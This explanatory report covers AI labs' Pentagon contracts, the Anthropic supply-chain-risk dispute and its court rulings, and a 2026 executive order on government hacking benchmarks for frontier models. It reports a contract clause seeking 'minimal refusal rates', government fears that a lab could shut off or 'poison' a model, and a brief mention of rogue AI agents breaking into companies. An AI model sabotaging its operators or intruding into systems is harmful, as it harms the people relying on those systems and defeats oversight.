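| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
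| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Safety filters | OpenAI decides | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Veto over a lawful use | None in the published language | None | Not public |

Google's terms come from reporting by The Information, a technology news site, as relayed by other outlets. PYMNTS reproduces the clause on surveillance and weapons, in which the parties agree on what the system "should not be used for". This is weaker than "shall not", and the exception for human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. If the reports are accurate,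 he is right, and Google also gave up control over the filters, the part of the system that could stop a forbidden use whatever the contract allows.

OpenAI got more, but the contract language is weaker than the company's summary of it. The company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Under the contract language, OpenAI's model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. OpenAI says later changes to the rules won't loosen the contract because it refers to the rules as they stand today. But in the published excerpt, only the sentence on testing includes the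 directive's date. The sentence on human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it covers later changes to the policy.

OpenAI may have obtained a limit on surveillance that goes beyond existing law. Its original language barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On March 2 it announced a clause against deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying such data is generally legal, so the clause would forbid a lawful use. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information that the military collects about Americans while watching someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth about this. Altman added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. This matters because, according to Fortune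 (2026), much of the NSA's work falls under a different part of federal law from ordinary military operations, and covert activities are conducted largely out of sight.

Outsiders can't confirm any of this from a full contract. OpenAI had not released one when The Intercept (2026) examined the deal in March, and a company official told a critic that she had no obligation to share its language. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not yet signed the March revision. In July OpenAI repeated that its contracts contained all three prohibitions. OpenAI's February 27 amendment, included in the contract papers released in September, has a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out the whole section. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, which proves little because The Intercept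 was still waiting for the papers on their classified deals.

The same papers contain the only sign that the Pentagon tried to shape the model itself. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract version with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both call it an early draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause and the Pentagon removed it. But the lawsuit had requested only final documents, and none of the released pages is marked as a draft. In a document both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI also agreed to a contract version with the same number as the one containing the clause. The government's lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

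If OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon asked for a change in training, the lab refused, and the Pentagon signed anyway. In that case, OpenAI kept its autonomy on that point, judged by who prevails after a refusal. If the clause did reach the final contract, the Pentagon gained some influence over how a frontier lab trains a model. Both parties support OpenAI's account, which is decent evidence for it, but both would be embarrassed if the clause had been included. Either way, the Pentagon was trying to avoid the problem in jhallard's scenario, where the model still refuses after the usage limits are gone.

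### How easily can the Pentagon change suppliers?

The Pentagon's bargaining power depends on whether it can do without any one lab. That was easiest on GenAI.mil, a site for controlled unclassified information. Staff can use it for tasks such as research and writing (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Google's Gemini was the only model at first. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the site, by the Pentagon's count. Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Air Force's Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

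The number of users on GenAI.mil overstates how much the military depends on it. In May the Pentagon said the site had hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official complained in September that he couldn't build agents there or connect the site to his inbox. He said he pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The Pentagon and this official may mean different things by "agent", but his department could clearly replace one chatbot on the site with another without much disruption.

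Classified work is a harder test because the military relied on Claude for it before 2026. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of this work had moved to other models. Work on Maven, the Pentagon's system for processing battlefield intelligence, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. He claimed that users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though he had an incentive to describe the change as a success. The episode suggests that replacing a lab in classified systems takes about half a year. That is fast enough for the Pentagon to credibly threaten to drop a lab, although a switch that long would be expensive.

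Michael said the earlier dependence on one model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel. Hegseth's January strategy also requires systems whose individual components the military can replace without the main contractor's help. Being able to switch suppliers gives the Pentagon more leverage over how models are used, as rivalry between labs generally does, but not over how they are trained.

### Can the Pentagon buy obedience?

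The sums are too small for that, at least so far. TechSpot puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a year in June 2025, when it signed the first contract. The arithmetic is simple:

- If the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in a year, it would supply $200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue.
- Biddle gives the contract a two-year term, which brings the yearly share down to 1 percent.
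- The obligated money was $2 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.02 percent, or less than two hours of sales.

OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had risen from $5.5 billion to $10 billion in six months. That is an increase of about $25 million a day, so the rate grew by the equivalent of the Pentagon contract's entire $200 million ceiling every eight days. For Google, the ceiling is 0.06 percent of the roughly $350 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2024. Anthropic raised about 400 times the ceiling when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The money would have meant most to xAI, the youngest of the four companies.

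The Pentagon would have had to spend $1 billion, five times the full contract ceiling, every year to supply even a tenth of OpenAI's mid-2025 revenue. The administration wanted nearly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, though much of that would have gone to drones. The request was in a bill meant to pass on Republican votes alone. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and analysts quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* think the bill probably won't pass.

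Losing other customers can hurt a lab far more than losing a Pentagon contract. Anthropic claims its exclusion from military work has cost it billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has tested that figure.

Older defense contractors did obey the Pentagon because they depended on its money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes a 1993 dinner, later known as the Last Supper, at which Pentagon leaders warned roughly two dozen defense executives that budgets were falling. The companies then merged until only a handful of large ones remained. The Pentagon was their biggest customer, and they needed Washington's approval to sell fighter jets abroad. OpenAI and Google can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, so money doesn't explain why they accepted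 its terms.

### Clearances, prestige and staff

A better explanation may be that the Pentagon offers labs access they can't buy. Only the government can grant a security clearance, and it can revoke one. A lab that wants to learn how its model performs on classified work, or whether someone is misusing it, needs people with clearances inside the military. OpenAI made such people one of its safeguards. Under its February amendment, OpenAI engineers can work at combatant commands and in theaters of war. They let the company see what its model does, but the Pentagon controls their access.

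Without that access, a lab can know very little about how its models are used. The Intercept reports that when a journalist asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A lab that doesn't know how its tools are used can't easily enforce a ban on a particular use, whatever the contract allows it to do about a breach.

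Staff ties influence a lab more slowly. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025) reports that OpenAI hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy and brought in Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Caroline Zier, once deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's national security strategy work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People with these backgrounds may find the Pentagon's requests more reasonable than a typical machine-learning researcher would, but they also help the lab because they know how the department buys things and which of its demands are negotiable.

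Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks the contract papers show that the labs are far more closely integrated with the Pentagon than anyone had understood, and that this casts doubt on the labs' supposed limits. The integration is well documented, but her inference is less certain because the blacked-out sections may contain the limits. The contracts that bring engineers into the military also involve the labs in making military strategy. The Pentagon also planned a working group of lab leaders, cloud providers and its own officials. OpenAI's July principles described the role of companies like itself as "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The labs and the Pentagon seem to be merging more than the Pentagon is taking command, because it gains influence over the labs by letting them influence it.

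Prestige is the weakest part of the argument. In the days after OpenAI's classified deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous rate and Claude became the most downloaded app in the country, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. Working for the Pentagon may impress banks and allied governments, but it can drive away a consumer company's users.

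### What employees' objections achieved

Researchers are the labs' scarcest resource, so their objections should count for more than the contracts' dollar value. They did in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, then a computer image-analysis program, and the company withdrew, according to NeuronFeed.

Eight years later, Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon anyway. More than 560 employees had published a letter opposing it hours before the news broke, The Next Web reported in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Miller's (2026) *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reports that the number of signatures passed 600 and that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract. Three days after the deal became public, Google was on the Pentagon's list of eight.

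The protest was much smaller, and Alphabet's workforce had roughly doubled in between. In 2025, Google had also dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, so employees could no longer hold the company to it. Competition mattered too, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed for classified work and the Pentagon would still have had other suppliers if Google had refused.

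Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that the tech workers who rallied to Anthropic's side in February were more numerous and had public support. Altman conceded that OpenAI's deal had been "definitely rushed", and within three days of signing the company announced the stronger language on surveillance. OpenAI presented the change as a clarification of what both sides already meant. The timing suggests that the backlash contributed to the change, and the Pentagon agreed to wording it had not offered the first time.

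## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

Anthropic is the only large AI company known to have refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", and the government tried to punish it for refusing. The fullest account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), an August 27 ruling in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

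### Two limits and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own models, called Claude Gov, under a usage policy that allowed work such as offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. The policy always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the Pentagon called these limits a danger at the time. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office gave the company one of the four prototype contracts it awarded in July 2025.

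In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued over them by email and exchanged draft clauses.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection would no longer apply once a model was good enough. He thought the law on surveillance was inadequate because AI could do things with data about Americans that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seemed to. That objection would last until Congress acted. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

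Michael argued that a supplier may not veto lawful military decisions. In a March 2 memo, he wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". As evidence, he cited a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a think tank that backed the government in court, states the principle well: officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country fights, and a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

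The principle is sound, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The facts support it less well. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation in question. Refusing to sell a product for a certain use also does not prevent that use if the buyer can go elsewhere.

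At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

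Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X a little over an hour later.

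### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Under its first title, the president can make a company accept an order that he considers necessary for national defense and fill it ahead of all others. He can also direct where materials, services and facilities go. The Pentagon puts a priority rating on hundreds of thousands of orders a year, mostly without dispute. Willfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act also protects companies that comply from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

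Other parts of the Act let the government subsidize the production of scarce goods and demand information. Biden used the information power to make labs report on training runs. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, so the Act is a poor tool for taking over a company.

The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms, and lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act can force such a change. The Act would have worked well if Anthropic had been short of computing power and had put commercial customers first, because a rated order would have given the military priority.

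Those who think the Defense Production Act lets the government override a supplier's conditions cite the president's power to require "acceptance and performance" of contracts. They argue that a contract consists of its terms, and that a supplier free to attach any condition could defeat every priority order by adding one the government can't accept. Those who disagree cite Commerce Department regulations, which let a company reject a priority order when the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic's two limits had been in its Pentagon policy from the start, so they could count as established terms. The government could reply that a rule about use isn't ordinarily a term of sale, and that Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the Pentagon once. The Commerce Department could also change the regulation, though only Congress can change the Act.

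An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. The same regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained never to refuse a military request would arguably be a new product. But the Act also lets the president place orders with anyone he finds capable of filling them. In 2020 Trump invoked it to have General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. GM had already begun work on them, though, so the episode didn't show whether a company could refuse.

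A lab would also object under the First Amendment, because a developer's choices about what its model will and won't write may count as speech, which the government generally can't compel. The nearest precedent is inconclusive. In 2016 the Justice Department obtained a court order under a different law requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected on similar grounds, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

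How much of this argument would have mattered depends on whether Anthropic could enforce its two limits on Claude Gov by technical means, and two courts later disagreed about that. Lin found that it could not, so the limits were purely contractual. In that case, an order striking them from the contract would have given the Pentagon everything it asked for. The appeals court in Washington reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, which means the Pentagon might also have needed an order to retrain the model.

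Hegseth never invoked the Act. To do so, he would have had to argue that Claude was essential, days after telling Anthropic that he had plenty of alternatives. Lin said that if Claude was essential to national security, it was odd to call Anthropic a threat to it. A buyer can need a product and distrust its seller, so the two claims don't quite contradict each other. But distrust would be a reason to replace Claude quickly, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to do so.

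### What Hegseth announced and what he signed

Hegseth wrote in his post that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic rents the computing it needs to train and run Claude from them. Read literally, the post would have forced each of them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Hegseth was therefore trying to use the Pentagon's power over its contractors to control the infrastructure that AI labs depend on.

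The documents he signed on March 3 are much narrower. They rely on two statutes about buying information technology, and neither lets the Pentagon tell a contractor whom to deal with in unrelated business.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed by Congress in | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
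| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from its national security systems | Exclude the supplier from covered purchases, including as a subcontractor |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome by early December 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Under either statute, Amazon could keep renting servers to Anthropic but could not build Claude into a system it sold to the Pentagon.

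The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity, but Hegseth did not withdraw it and the lawyers declined to accept a court order against it. The ban could do harm even if it was unlawful, because the Pentagon can quietly pass over contractors that ignored the secretary's wishes. Law firms told clients to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

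Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

### How the courts ruled

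Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes are heard in different courts. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose other suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the court in Washington ruled.

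That court, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, ruled the other way on April 8, refusing to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Without deciding who was right, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war with Iran. MeriTalk reported that, for the time being, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

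#### The California ruling

Lin's final ruling, on August 27, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor, on several independent grounds. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had denounced the company's arrogance and ideology. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by penalizing Anthropic before telling it why or letting it respond.

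She found that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped the safeguards. Its own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to explain to Congress what milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not.

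She found the official reasons implausible too, partly because they kept changing. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government accepted that Anthropic could not reach a model already running on Pentagon systems, and argued instead that the company might "poison" the next one. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it.

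Judge Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to drop a supplier, which matters for the wider question of control. She ruled against his order because he gave it as a punishment. She also struck down the Pentagon's section 3252 designation and granted a permanent injunction against the sanctions, but agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

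#### The Washington ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the ruling, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view. Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude that had blocked some requests from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The judges therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

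Anthropic had argued that the statute covers only malicious conduct, since "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. The majority instead read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", so the supplier's motive doesn't matter, according to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, the statute could cover almost any developer, because every developer controls how its model behaves.

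The majority excused the lack of warning because the need was urgent and Anthropic got a chance to respond afterwards. It agreed that Anthropic's statements were protected speech and that the designation hurt the company, but it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its statements.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, questions the factual basis of the ruling because Anthropic had resolved the refusals that the judges cited. Lin's account supports this at least for the case the government raised most, in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

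Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

#### Which court had the better argument?

The two rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes. Only section 3252 uses "adversary", and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". But the courts directly disagreed about why the government acted.

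The timing supports the Pentagon's account more than Lin allowed. Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused, and Anthropic would have missed the deadline even if it had refused privately. But the press had been covering the quarrel for weeks by then, and Michael listed the company's publicity among his reasons. The government also told Lin that it would worry about secret changes to Claude whatever contract Anthropic signed, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal was the only cause. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to drop Anthropic, but not the ban on all commercial activity or the order to the Treasury and the housing regulators, for which Lin's account is more convincing.

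The D.C. Circuit's ruling has the broader effect because it treats what a lab trains its model to refuse as a lawful ground for exclusion. The Pentagon still can't tell Anthropic how to train Claude, but it can now exclude the company over how it does so.

### Where the designation stands

By early December 2026 the designation under section 4713 of FASCSA, a 2018 law, was in force, and the section 3252 designation was not. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement. A company whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in its government work, report this, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells it to. It is unclear whether the duty extends to office tasks outside the contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to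 vary from case to case.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or with all its judges. The company argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

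Courts seldom grant such requests, but this one has better odds than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. No decision had surfaced by early December.

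### The government kept using Anthropic's models

On March 4, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The military meanwhile kept using Claude, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The military missed its own September 1 deadline for removing Anthropic's products.

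Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for defensive cybersecurity work, on April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. On April 17 Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on it, and Anthropic called the talks productive. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's newest model while the department's lawyers defended excluding the company.

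The government offered Lin no evidence to explain this. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that the continuing work was limited, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubts that.

In September Trump and Amodei had dinner, less than seven months after Trump had called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". The dinner was a sign of better relations, but it changed no one's legal position. The Pentagon kept its designation of Anthropic, and two months later government lawyers were still fighting the rehearing.

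This dependence gave Anthropic some protection that few other companies could count on. Officials wanted Mythos because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which an ordinary chatbot could not match. Anthropic's protection will last only until a rival has a model that does the same job.

### What the punishment cost, and what it bought

The dispute showed that the government can hurt a lab quickly. Two social media posts led a dozen or so agencies to drop Anthropic before anyone had written down a reason. The courts were much slower. Anthropic waited four weeks for Lin's first order, and nine months after the posts it was still excluded from Pentagon work.

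The sanctions did less damage than they might have. Anthropic had forecast that the full set would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The injunction kept most of the sanctions from taking effect, and in November the company held its record share sale. The government argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation proved it had suffered no harm, but as Lin replied, the company had prospered while the injunction protected it. Nobody knows how it would have fared if Amazon and Google had taken Hegseth's post literally.

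Hegseth also failed to get what he had asked for. Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses", and no one compelled it to retrain Claude. The Pentagon went to other suppliers, as one would expect of a customer whose vendor has kept its autonomy. But the government also tried to stop Anthropic's other business, which is more like the behavior of a sovereign than a customer. The court in California blocked that attempt. The court in Washington let the government keep the designation, which goes beyond ending a contract because it also bars Anthropic from working under other companies' contracts.

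No other large lab is known to have refused the Pentagon's phrase since February, though Anthropic's survival and its win in one court could have encouraged them to. Of the labs that had to choose, OpenAI signed for classified work on the day of the posts, and Google signed about a month after Lin had found the sanctions probably unlawful. Google may have wanted the contract anyway, so its decision doesn't prove it was afraid to refuse.

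The industry objected through its lawyers and its staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their own names, and the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs from technology trade associations, retired officers and 149 former judges. After the September ruling, one of those associations, CCIA, protested in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the term would cover a logistics firm that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that cuts off a government customer for not paying its bills.

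The ruling gives labs that sell to the Pentagon a reason to be careful about writing limits into contracts and training models to refuse. If either can support a designation, the least risky course is to accept broad terms and settle for softer wording, as OpenAI and Google had done before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

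## Who decides when a frontier model is released?

The Pentagon and Anthropic's dispute was over how the company's models could be used, and labs still decided when to launch new ones. No federal law required them to ask permission first, and the White House had called release the developer's decision in its 2025 Action Plan. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers.

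### The testing agreements

Before that, the government's main role in releases was testing models with the developers' consent. CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave its staff access to major new models before and after launch. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed too, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

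Under these agreements, CAISI looks for national security risks and tells the lab what it found, but the lab still decides when to release the model. Labs have practical reasons to sign, since government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that lab staff lack. Meta was the frontier lab that had not signed. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House had publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing.

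### The order of June 2, step by step

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led officials to consider stronger measures. The company claimed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, CSIS reports. The White House chose a voluntary scheme instead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the last-minute calls before Trump called off a signing on May 21. He signed a revised text on June 2.

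The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the text of this order, number 14409. Its section on new models works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. They had 60 days, until August 1.
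2. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on secrecy, intellectual property and disloyal insiders apply to the officials who get access.
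4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their software first.
5. Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but wrote poor attack code would fall outside the scheme. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the threshold may never become public because the tests are classified, so a lab may have to ask whether its model meets it. Latham doubts that the government will cover many more models than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

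The 30 days come before a model goes to selected partners, not before its public release, as many news reports say. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on September 1 and to everyone on November 1. The government's window runs from August 2 to September 1. The next two months are the partner stage, on which Trump set no limit. An essay in Just Security, a national security law journal, argues that this stage could matter more than the window, because partners may keep privileged access indefinitely and, if the industry signs up, the government gets a lasting say over who has the best models. Before the order, Anthropic had picked its Mythos partners itself.

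But the order gives the government no power to keep a model in the partner stage. A lab that did not want to wait any longer could release its model to the public, and the Just Security essay concedes that the whole mechanism depends on the industry's cooperation.

### From 90 days to 30

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. That draft was already voluntary and differed mainly in giving the government a window of up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). BGR also notes that the final text added the secretary of commerce to the chain of consultation, which in the draft had gone straight to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ten days later, the secretary turned out to hold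 the real power.

The law firm Jones Walker calls the shorter window a "tell". It argues that if the review did important safety work, cutting it by two-thirds would have sacrificed some of that work, and that the people who objected plainly saw the review as a threat to competitiveness. The firm adds that the scheme looks like oversight but includes no power to say no, which is true of the order. Its first point is less certain, because a team with a finished benchmark might need only a few weeks to test one kind of ability. The benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is enough.

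The administration finished the details of the framework by August 3 and met industry representatives the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This was weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish it, and that people familiar with it told Politico it covers only the top American models.

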